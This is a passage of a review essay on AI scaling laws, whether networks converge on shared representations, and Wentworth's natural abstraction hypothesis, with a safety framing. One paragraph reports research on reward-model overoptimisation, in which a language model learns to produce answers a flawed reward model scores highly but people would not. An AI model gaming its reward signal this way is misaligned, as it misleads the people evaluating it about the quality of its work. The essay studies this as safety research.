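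Cotra and Denain analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the factor is between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear.

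At first this seems to conflict with the scaling law. Each row in the table above uses 100 times as much computation as the row before it, or 10,000 times as much where the table skips a size. Each hundredfold increase lowers the corrected loss by less than the one before, by 0.91, then 0.40, then 0.18. If computation grew at a steady rate and nothing else changed, the loss should have fallen more and more slowly.

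But OpenAI plotted loss against dates, which the formula does not include. Raschka wished for the same chart with computation on the horizontal axis, which would separate two possible causes, a faster increase in computation and better methods. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for both. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had plenty of unused computing power. This explanation is a guess, but it does not require a new scaling law.

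Better methods can have effects of this size. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training data and network designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. In small training runs, better data had the same effect as a 12.0-fold increase in computation, and better designs had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, together they match a 44-fold increase. In the corrected fit, that much more computation would lower the loss of the 10-billion-parameter model from 2.13 to 1.98. This conversion to loss is only rough, because Patel and Han judged their models by performance on tasks.

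Hestness's team thought that better designs moved the curve without changing its exponent, which is probably too simple. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that help more as computation grows. In an invented example, a method is worth 1.1 times the computation at one scale and 4 times at 100,000 times that scale. If the benefit grows steadily in between, the exponent for computation rises by about 11%. A curve fitted to small models trained with the old method would then have the wrong height and slope for models trained with the new one.

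So the acceleration does not contradict the scaling law. It is consistent with the law holding only for a fixed method, but it can't establish this, because OpenAI did not publish the computation used to train each model. But defenders of the law could attribute every departure from it to a change of method, much as Adler could explain any case. To avoid this, they need to define beforehand what counts as the same method, train a series of models with it, and accept a departure from the curve as a failure of the law.

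The chart may also be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could hide some progress. The test set was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it was.

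### From loss to safety

To forecast dangerous capabilities, researchers must predict a model's loss from the computation used to train it, then predict what the model can do from its loss. The agreement across text, images and video is relevant only to the first step. It gives some reason to expect that loss will fall smoothly with more computation on a new kind of data, though researchers would still have to measure the exponent.

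The second step is much less reliable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) examined models whose parameters are public. Among those with the same loss, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as the scores of the best public models, so tracking loss alone would have missed around half of the progress.

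The 2026 acceleration shows a gap in the other direction. Techkoll reports that two capability indexes show no matching break in trend. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long sequences of output tokens, for example to reason before answering. Improving at this can raise scores while loss stays flat, as seems to have happened at OpenAI between 2023 and 2025.

Results on individual tasks are also mixed. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published results and found that performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. But later that year, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple found that when they kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, a power law described the logarithm of accuracy well on several popular tests, for models of up to 17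 billion parameters. Both results could be right, since Krajewski's team held constant much of what varied in the earlier studies.

Pachocki proposed that companies hold back at agreed levels of loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training. But he considers it an incomplete basis for safety limits, partly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Limits on loss could be useful even if nobody knows which abilities appear at which loss, but someone has to choose the levels. Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Experiments with images and video can't help with that prediction, because they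 don't show when a language model will be able to write a dangerous computer virus.

Another safety argument uses a different kind of scaling law. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then train a language model to score well on it. If this training goes too far, the language model learns to give answers that the reward model rates highly but people would not. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate its ratings.

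Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original ones. When the developers generated many answers and kept the one that the small reward model scored highest, the true score followed d(p − qd), where p and q are constants. If p is 1 and q is 0.2, the true score rises to a peak of 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to zero when d is 5. The peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. With reinforcement learning, the formula was d(p − q log d). The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the developers could estimate how much optimisation a larger one would allow before the true score began to fall.

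The agreement across data types gives this second law almost no support. Although it is also called a scaling law, it has little in common with the curves for loss. Its curve rises and then falls because a flawed judge is being exploited, and Gao's team tested it only on text, with a network in place of people. Anyone who wants to rely on it for future systems would need to repeat the experiment with human judges and with other kinds of task, such as writing software or controlling robots, to find out whether p and q still change smoothly.

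## Whether neural networks converge on the same representations

Scaling laws describe how well a network performs, but two networks with the same loss could still represent what they have learned in completely different ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve. They think this happens even between networks trained on text and networks trained on images, because all of them are approaching the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, with text and images as the shadows of one world. If the hypothesis is right, a method for finding a concept inside one AI system might also work on others, including future ones.

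When a network processes a photograph or a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a vector. Researchers can compare two networks by looking at which items each one gives similar vectors. If both put cats near dogs and far from lorries, their representations are alike in that respect. Comparing the vectors number by number wouldn't work, because the 17th number in one network's vector may have nothing to do with the 17th in the other's.

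Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove that in an idealised world, where every event has exactly one counterpart in each medium, certain networks learn to make the similarity of two things, such as rain and umbrellas, equal to their mutual information, up to a constant. Mutual information is also the quantity in Myrvold's formula, and in the idealised world it is the same for pictures and words. In the real world it often differs, because people rarely write down some things that pictures show, such as that a banana is yellow.

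### Comparing neighbours

The main test uses 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions:

1. Give the images to a vision network and the captions to a language network.
2. For each image, list the k other images with the closest vectors. Do the same for its caption.
3. Count the items that appear on both lists and divide by k.
4. Average the result over all the items.

Here is an invented example with six items and k = 2.

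| Item | Closest two by image | Closest two by caption | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog, wolf | Dog, tomato | 1/2 |
| Dog | Wolf, cat | Cat, wolf | 2/2 |
| Wolf | Dog, cat | Dog, cat | 2/2 |
| Red car | Fire engine, tomato | Fire engine, dog | 1/2 |
| Fire engine | Red car, tomato | Red car, dog | 1/2 |
| Tomato | Fire engine, red car | Cat, dog | 0/2 |

The vision network groups the tomato with other red things, while the language network groups it with pets, perhaps because the captions mention kitchens. The average overlap is 3.5/6, or 0.58. This is less agreement than it seems, because each item has only five possible neighbours, so two unrelated networks would score 2/5, or 0.4, on average. This null baseline falls to 10/1,023, or about 0.01, with 1,024 items and k = 10.

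Huh and colleagues found that better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models. The highest similarity score was 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours matched. The researchers left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

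They made some of their choices after seeing results. They first tried another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), and found only a very weak trend. Representing a caption by the vector of its last token gave no strong signal, so they averaged over all its tokens. They also reported the best-matching pair of layers for each pair of networks. They were open about all this, but each choice makes it easier for a false hypothesis to fit the data.

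### What unrelated networks would score

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that similarity scores can rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. The problem is worst for measures such as CKA, which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, not just near neighbours.

One cause is width, the number of numbers in each vector. With 1,024 items, the squared correlation between two unrelated lists of random numbers averages 1/1,023. That is tiny, but two networks with 1,000 numbers per item have a million such pairs of lists, and the squared correlations add up to almost 1,000. CKA divides this total by a measure of each network's internal similarity. If all the numbers are random and independent, the result is about d/(n + d), where d is the width and n the number of items. Unrelated networks would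 then score 0.11 at a width of 128, 0.5 at 1,024 and 0.89 at 8,192. (The numbers inside a real network are correlated with one another, which makes the effect smaller.)

Depth can also inflate the similarity score between two networks. If one has 24 layers and the other has 32, there are 768 pairs of layers to compare, and the best score among them will be high partly by luck.

Shuffling deals with both problems. Researchers keep the images in order, reassign the captions at random and recalculate the score. They repeat this, say, 200 times, and find the level t that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If the real score is s, the corrected score is (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if s is below t. For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a t of 0.4 becomes 0.17. To allow for depth, they apply each shuffle to every layer and record the best score, so that chance can inflate the shuffled scores as much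 as the real one.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same images and captions as the original test. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The networks' representations matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on which items are neighbours.

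### Fifteen million items

In a set of 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Two networks can then pick the same neighbour because the set contains no other car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger sets. When they compared the ten nearest neighbours (k = 10), the matching score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Given more cars, the vision model's closest match might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a car of the same make in any pose.

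A lower score is expected, because picking the same ten items out of 15 million is much harder. But pairs of networks that both handle images, or both handle text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged sets. The comparison slightly favors these pairs, because one consisted of two sizes of the same language model. Another consisted of vision models trained with different methods, so similarity between related models can't explain all of the agreement.

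When Koepke and colleagues instead set k to the closest 1% of the set, so that it grew with the set, the score stayed about the same. In a set of 15 million, that is 150,000 items, enough for a broad category. They conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but arrange the details differently.

They also reinterpret Gröger's result. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is again about 1%, so they argue that the "local" agreement that survived shuffling was really coarse agreement. This seems right about what the test measured, but that doesn't mean the agreement is due to chance. With 15 million items, chance would give a score of less than one in a million, so even 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level. The hypothesis needs more than above-chance agreement, though, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

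In a further experiment, Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for photographs in 1,000 classes. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words, so short captions were not the whole problem. They also compared how the networks ranked all the distances between photographs. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. The figure was 77–85% for photographs within a single class, so we can't conclude that the two kinds of model share no detail.

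The trend that made the hypothesis attractive has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, many of them newer. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than the average of those newer scores did. On two easier language tests, which many recent models have nearly mastered, the trend partly continued.

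### Networks that have learned nothing

Shuffling can show that two networks are more alike than unrelated ones would be, but not that training made them so. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems and included untrained copies with random parameters. The untrained copies were more alike than the trained models, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Usama and Chang conclude that these networks start out similar because they share a design, and that training makes them less alike.

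These are raw scores, so width probably inflates them. By the formula above, unrelated random vectors with 3,000 numbers each would score 0.79 on 800 items. But the untrained copies also shared more of their five nearest neighbours, with an overlap of 0.592 against 0.435 for the trained networks, and the null baseline for that measure is only 0.006. The untrained copies probably overlap this much because both networks receive the same text. Even a random network tends to give similar vectors to problems that share many words, and shuffling the problems destroys this similarity along with any that training produced.

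The result still doesn't show that training adds no agreement. Trained networks may have stopped grouping problems by wording and started grouping some of them by meaning. If so, they could have more learned agreement despite a lower score. Testing this would require checking whether trained networks share neighbours that untrained ones don't.

Similarity between untrained networks also doesn't explain the match between images and captions, because a photograph and its caption share no words that a random network could pass along. Results from untrained copies are mainly a reason for caution when comparing networks that receive the same input.

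Usama and Chang also found the point in each model at which a simple test could first predict whether its answer would be right. CKA between the models averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models seem to encode a problem in similar ways and then compute their answers differently.

### Translating without a dictionary

Some evidence for convergence doesn't depend on a similarity score. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, which translates one text model's vectors into another's. They trained it on a million vectors from each model, made from different passages, so it never saw the same text encoded by both models. Translated vectors had to be indistinguishable from the second model's real ones, preserve the similarities between texts, and match the original vectors when translated back.

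For each new text, the researchers checked whether its translated vector was closer to the right target than to any of 8,191 others. Some pairs of models passed nearly every time without translation because they were derived from the same earlier model. The results are more convincing for pairs derived from different earlier models, whose vectors almost never matched before translation but matched 82–100% of the time after it. This kind of translation would still work if one model's vectors were randomly rotated, but not if the models arranged meanings in unrelated ways, so its success is good evidence that these text models share a structure.

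The structure may come largely from the data, since both sets of passages came from one collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, pairs of models with different ancestors matched between 1% and 60% of the time. With CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, the range was 0–72%. The method is also unstable, so Jha and colleagues had to train several translators for each pair and keep the best. Even so, the translations were good enough to be a security risk, because they revealed some information about as many as 80% of a small sample of company emails from vectors alone.

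Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe work by Schnaus and colleagues, who had a computer match ten classes of image with ten words without any examples of correct pairs. It found up to 100% of the matches by comparing the similarities among the images with those among the words. Koepke's account would lead us to expect success with ten broad classes.

Researchers can also join the first layers of one network to the last layers of another, with a simple adapter between them, and see whether the combination works. It often does for vision models trained on different data. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the test to networks that predict how an environment will change. Several joined pairs could still plan well, though differences in design limited the agreement.

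### Shared features and circuits

Two networks could arrange items in similar ways and still compute differently. In interpretability research, the universality hypothesis covers both the features a network detects and the circuits that combine them. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues found units that respond to curves in the early layers of many vision models. Amil Dravid and colleagues later found "Rosetta neurons", single units that respond to the same visual patterns in models with different designs, tasks and training data. These findings are more specific than a similarity score, but all the models learned from photographs, and almost any photograph contains edges and curves.

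In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested the idea on small networks whose workings they could describe almost completely. One task was addition on a clock with 113 hours. A network can solve it by turning each number a into the angle 2πka/113 and adding the angles. Any whole number k from 1 to 56 works. The general method was the same for the other tasks, such as predicting the result of rearranging five objects twice, but with tables of numbers in place of angles.

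All the networks used some version of this method, but they differed in the equivalent of k. Fifty networks trained to rearrange five objects, identical except for their random starting points, learned different tables and different numbers of them. Chughtai and colleagues called this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles, and against strong universality, in which they share the particular circuits. Someone who fully understood one of the 50 networks would know what kind of circuit to look for in the others, but not which particular circuits each one contained.

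Even the shared method is open to dispute. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later analyzed networks trained on the same kind of task and described a different algorithm. If two careful teams can interpret such small networks differently, a finding that large networks share a circuit needs to be checked by someone who doesn't expect that result.

Usama and Chang cite a 2025 proof by Braun, Grant and Saxe that two networks' outputs can match while their representations differ, and the reverse. Usama and Chang also switched off individual attention heads, which move information between tokens. In models with one common attention design, switching off the most important head changed 43–63% of the answers, compared with 20% in models with another design. CKA did not reveal this difference.

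### Comparisons with brains

Brains seem to offer a more independent test, since they learn from experience and not from the internet. The usual measure of similarity between a network and a brain is the brain score. People read or listen to a text in a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain, and a network processes the same text. Researchers then fit a weighted sum of the network's activations to predict the scanner's signal. The brain score is the correlation between the predicted and measured signals.

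López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies and judged that they support the Platonic hypothesis. The studies' results are more mixed. In one, brain scores rose steadily with the logarithm of a model's size. In another, models trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear, did nearly as well as models trained on billions.

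Size is also a problem here, because a weighted sum of 9,216 numbers can fit a signal more easily than a sum of 768. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) controlled for this in 25 models and found that larger ones did no better. On most data sets, trained models predicted nothing that untrained copies of the same size could not. But of the other studies in López-Cardona's review, one found agreement in the brain's language regions that neither the individual words nor the model's skill at predicting the next word could explain, and another found that agreement grew during training. So it remains unclear how much of a brain score reflects anything the network learned.

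Direct comparisons of representations in brains and language models find small correlations. In a study that Ramidi and Scharp describe, electrodes recorded people's brain activity while they listened to stories. The similarities between words in the recordings correlated at about 0.086 with those in a language model that takes context into account, and at 0.057 with those in one that doesn't.

Vision may be a better case. Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues showed people 92 pictures of objects and found that their brain activity grouped the pictures in a somewhat similar way to monkeys' brain activity. Human culture can't account for the match, because monkeys don't share it, but common ancestry could.

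### Which agreement remains

The evidence looks weaker given what the networks have in common besides the world they represent. If half the variance in the errors of 16 language models came from their shared web text and design, they would count as about 1.9 independent models by the rough formula for dependent sources.

Some agreement between the networks' representations of images and text remains, mostly about broad categories. Shuffling rules out chance as the explanation, and the networks' shared design can't easily explain why they match the right photographs with the right captions.

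Shared data is harder to rule out. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and they wrote the captions in the test to go with the images. Ramidi and Scharp point out that language models place "dragon" near "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, and that vision models do much the same with pictures of dragons, even though dragons don't exist. They conclude that the common source is the world as people experience and describe it, and that convergence does not show that models capture the fundamental structure of reality. Huh and colleagues could reply that people's descriptions are part of the world that produces the data. But that would make the hypothesis much less useful for predicting how a system trained on something else, such as radar or a robot's movements, would represent things. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that robotics has not yet shown the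 same convergence.

A stronger test would use data that people did little to select. Researchers could train one network on sound from underwater microphones and another on satellite images of the same waters, then check whether both networks group places and times similarly. They would need to choose the similarity measure and the number of neighbours beforehand, and also test untrained copies and shuffled data. The choice of test items matters too, since *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the models alone are unlikely to explain how well their representations match.

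Even a perfect match between two networks' vectors would not show what the vectors stand for. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, borrow an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which a horse seen in poor light triggers the state that dogs normally trigger. Two networks that both made this mistake would agree about the horse. Similarity scores compare networks only with one another, so they can't show whether networks that agree are right.

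Huh and colleagues suggested that if larger models are approaching an accurate picture of reality, they should make fewer false statements. Usama and Chang found that models' representations were more similar on problems that most of the models got wrong than on problems that most got right (CKA of 0.897 versus 0.830). Mathematics was the exception. The difference is modest and the scores are raw, but a developer who uses one model to check another should not assume that two models with similar representations will make different mistakes.

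## Natural abstractions and what they would mean for safety

Similarity measurements can show that two networks group things alike, but not why. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers an explanation. An abstraction is a summary that discards most of the detail about something and keeps what is useful for prediction. Wentworth proposes that compact summaries capture most of what anyone could predict about the world, that many kinds of mind will settle on the same ones, and that ordinary human concepts such as "tree" are among them. If he is right, people might be able to recognise the concepts inside an advanced AI system, and perhaps use them to control what it does.

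### Summaries that survive noise

Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) uses a gas in a sealed box as its model case. Whenever two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their motion grows. If each collision multiplies an error by ten, an observer who knows a molecule's velocity to nine decimal places will lose track of it after about nine collisions, and a molecule of air goes through several billion a second. Collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box. Wentworth argues that even a superintelligence would have to use these three quantities, since nothing else it could realistically measure helps to predict the gas for long.

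*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) explains the hypothesis with another of Wentworth's examples, a rotating gear, before criticising it. Dividing the speed of any small patch of the gear by its distance from the axle gives the rotation speed of the whole gear. A patch 2 centimetres out that moves at 10 centimetres per second and a patch 4 centimetres out that moves at 20 both give 5 radians per second. The rest of the gear gives no such information about the jiggling of a single atom. Wentworth guesses that natural abstractions consist of this repeated information, because it is what reaches distant things. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know where the cat is heading, but the movement of each hair on the cat will never affect the mouse in a way it could predict.

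Repetition alone doesn't determine which quantities become separate concepts. Every patch of the gear reveals its temperature as well as its speed, so every patch also reveals any mixture of the two, such as twice the speed plus three times the temperature. The hypothesis therefore also claims that minds will use speed and temperature themselves rather than mixtures of them. This is probably its most testable claim.

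### Natural latents and the translation theorem

A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define a natural latent of two parts of the world by two conditions:

1. Someone who knows the latent learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other.
2. Someone who sees either part alone can work out the latent.

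*Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives an example in which an artist draws random green and purple lines and sends a friend a copy of only the green ones. The friend then adds new purple lines at random. The green pattern is a natural latent of the two pictures because both contain it and they have nothing else in common.

Suppose there are four equally likely green patterns and each artist picks one of eight purple patterns at random. Each picture contains 2 + 3 = 5 bits. Seeing the first picture reduces the uncertainty about the second from 5 bits to 3, so their mutual information is 2 bits. Someone who already knows the green pattern learns nothing more about the second picture from the first.

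Suppose one mind remembers only the green pattern, while another remembers the whole first picture. Both can explain why the pictures resemble each other, but the second mind also stores 3 bits of irrelevant information about the purple lines. The second mind can work out the green pattern from what it remembers, but the first can't work out the purple lines.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that this holds in general. If one mind uses a natural latent, then any latent that fully accounts for the connection between the two parts is enough to determine it. In the exact case, the proof takes four steps:

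1. Call the natural latent N and the other mind's latent M. By the second condition, someone can calculate N from the first part or from the second, and the two answers always agree.
2. Hold M at one value. The two parts are now independent, because M accounts for their whole connection.
3. The two calculations of N are therefore independent as well. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies.
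4. So N has just one value for each value of M, and anyone who knows M can know N.

They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. The other mind might use the whole first part or the whole second part as its latent, so a concept that is certain to translate must be possible to work out from either part alone.

The theorem still applies when its conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, noting which side came up more often, and then repeating the process. The two batches usually give the same result unless the coin is almost fair. Seeing only the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the result of the first, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, on average, about which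 side came up more often.

The theorem assumes a lot about the two minds and the world. The minds must make the same predictions about the two parts and divide the world into those parts in the same way. Each mind must have a latent that accounts for the whole connection between the parts. A natural latent must also exist, and often none does. Suppose two towns each have rain on half of all days, and their weather matches on 80% of days. "Rain in the first town" fails the second condition, because someone who sees only the second town's weather is left with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it. A summary that ignores the weather fails the first condition, because it leaves the towns' 0.28 bits of mutual information unexplained. Only measurement can show how often natural latents exist, because the theorem just identifies which concepts would translate if they existed.

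Wentworth and Lorell earlier used a looser definition, which they say in their post introducing the paper gives much less satisfying guarantees. Under that definition, an observer must be able to learn as much about the latent from either part alone as from both together, but need not be able to determine it exactly. For example, low temperatures might fog a mirror and give someone goose bumps. An observer who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from the skin, but still doesn't know the exact temperature. Under the strict definition, the natural latent here is roughly whether the temperature is low enough to fog the mirror.

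In August 2025 the two announced a proof that a strict natural latent exists whenever a loose one does, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step that nobody could repair. A year later Lorell used language models to produce a new, computer-checked proof. It limits the strict latent's total error to 1,771 times the loose one's, and others soon lowered the factor to 96. If the loose latent's error is 0.001 bits, a factor of 1,771 allows an error of about 1.8 bits, more than the one bit a yes-or-no concept can hold. A factor of 96 allows only about 0.1 bits. The translation theorem doesn't depend on this result, but it makes strict natural latents easier to find because researchers can look for loose ones first.

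### Gaps between the theorems and the hypothesis

In 2023 Chan and colleagues objected that Wentworth's theorems covered only information, not how a mind stores it. The product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them from the product can be impractically slow. Likewise, an AI system's internal states might determine a human concept that nobody could extract in practice. Wentworth agreed, and *The Plan* still lists the representation of natural abstractions as an unsolved problem.

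Another objection was that redundancy depends on how one describes a system. Suppose two particles are always close together, either both far to the left or both far to the right. Each particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant information. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles, and if those two quantities are independent, the redundancy disappears. Wentworth answered that physical influences are local, which strongly favours dividing the world into neighbouring patches. One of the critics replied that physicists often find it reasonable to describe even many particles by their centre of mass. The 2025 theorem doesn't settle this, because it assumes that the two minds agree on how to divide the system into parts.

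Wentworth had also called it "basically proven" that far fewer quantities than a system contains can summarise what matters about it at a distance. Chan and colleagues pointed out that the theorems did not establish how many quantities were needed, and Wentworth conceded that the claim was too strong. Nor did any theorem imply that different minds would converge, or that their concepts would be separate from one another. Chan and colleagues still thought that intuition and examples gave substantial evidence for many of the claims, but they wanted people to stop treating the theorems as that evidence.

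Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had independently hoped for a theory like Wentworth's, and questioned him about it at length. Soares found that the main theorem at the time applied only to infinitely many variables, so it didn't cover ordinary objects such as windows, of which there are finitely many. The 2025 theorem fixes this problem, since it covers two variables and quantifies the errors. It doesn't resolve his other objection, which was that a related theorem assumed a small summary of the observations already existed, whereas he wanted to know why and when such summaries exist. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap. Soares guessed that if the definition is loose enough to include windows, there will be very many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals will largely determine which of them it uses.

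Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, makes some progress on convergence by studying whether the smallest transducers that behave almost identically must also have almost the same structure. A transducer is a model with hidden states that takes in actions and produces observations. For two restricted classes of transducer, the structures must be almost the same, under certain conditions. For transducers in general, some simple behaviours can come from very different structures. Whether AI systems converge would then depend on which class describes them. Experiments have found partial signs of one of the restricted classes inside networks, but Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found the other.

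### Whether a missing concept counts against the hypothesis

Some critics doubt that anything could refute the hypothesis. In an online debate, one critic imagined two AI systems that explore the same world with the same goals, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. The second system never forms a concept of blue, and the critic expected defenders to blame the camera. They could also blame a small brain if a tarantula had no concept of Bulgaria, or a lack of exposure if someone on a remote island had no concept of a laptop.

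A system's goals can also affect which concepts it learns. Suppose two systems can turn the squares of a six-by-six board black or white. One scores points for a black top half and a white bottom half, the other for a white rim and a black middle. If both have to keep their programs short, the first will probably learn the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle". The critic complained that once defenders require similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, they are claiming little more than that identical systems have identical concepts.

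Defenders replied that a general intelligence can acquire a concept by many routes, as when some deaf-blind people follow speech by feeling a speaker's face. If the two systems played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict its moves. Wentworth also claims only that the number of natural concepts is limited and that each mind uses the ones it needs. On that reading, a mind that lacks a concept isn't a counterexample.

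The defenders are right about the camera, because the second system receives no information about colour. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem explicitly excludes this case by requiring both minds to make the same predictions about the same observations. But every such exclusion narrows the claim, and a future AI system may well have unfamiliar senses and goals. A fair test would first make sure that a system has the data and memory for a concept, and a use for it. The critic said it would then count against the hypothesis if the islander moved to a city, worked on a laptop ten hours a day and still had no concept of a laptop. The equivalent for an AI system would be predicting the behaviour of gears as well as an engineer does, but using a fixed mixture of speed and temperature from which nobody could recover either. Researchers would have to say in advance how much training is enough, because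 otherwise a defender could always ask for more.

### What each field could have contradicted

Defenders of the hypothesis cite evidence from physics, animal vision, child word learning and neural networks. Physics provides the clearest test. The claim is that only energy, number of molecules and volume help to predict the behavior of an ordinary gas long after its molecules have mixed. A fourth such quantity would contradict this claim, and physicists have had ample opportunity to find one but have not.

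The entropy of a classical gas depends on how finely one divides up the possible states of its molecules, so a critic with a background in physics objected in 2026 that even this summary depends on the observer's choices. But a finer division only adds a constant to the entropy and doesn't change which quantities collisions conserve. The critic's stronger objection is that a gas at equilibrium is an unusually simple system, so finding a compact summary of it is weak evidence that trees or windows have equally compact ones. It is also no evidence about which summaries minds use.

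Chan and colleagues quote a survey by Jan Kirchner, which reports that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to edges at particular angles. Biologists could have found that flies see without such neurons. Flies and macaques are also fairly independent cases, since their last common ancestor probably had only rudimentary eyes. But detecting edges is an efficient way to encode almost any image, so someone who rejects the hypothesis would also expect these animals to do it. The survey also reports differences, such as neurons that form pinwheel patterns in the visual cortex of some species but not others.

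Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell infer that babies must have ruled out nearly all possible meanings before they hear the word. If a word could equally well refer to any of a million categories, and each example ruled out half of those that remained, a baby would need about 20 examples. If three are enough, the baby must have been choosing among only about eight categories. Psychologists could instead have found that children need hundreds of examples, or that adults can't learn the everyday words of a distant culture. But children and their teachers have the same kind of brain, so this supports convergence among humans and is only weak evidence about other minds.

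Neural networks are the most relevant to AI, but most learn from data that people made, and so far they mostly agree on broad categories. The 2026 critic argues that adding scientific data wouldn't remove the human influence, because people design cameras for the light they can see and point satellites at places that interest them. On this view, a network trained only on simulations of protein folding or of the early universe might form concepts that don't match ours at all. Researchers could test this prediction. If such networks instead formed concepts that physicists already use, that would be much better evidence for Wentworth than another match between photographs and captions.

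Researchers found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself without seeing human games. This makes the result more independent than most existing evidence for natural abstractions. AlphaZero could have played superbly without representing anything a chess player would recognise. However, people invented the rules of chess, and a chessboard is far simpler than the world.

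Some evidence against natural abstractions comes from networks that learned to classify photographs from a standard collection. They relied more on texture than on shape, whereas people find shape more natural. A defender of the idea suggested that this is because humans evolved with moving images while the networks saw only still ones. That reply is reasonable if it leads to a test, such as whether networks trained on video rely more on shape.

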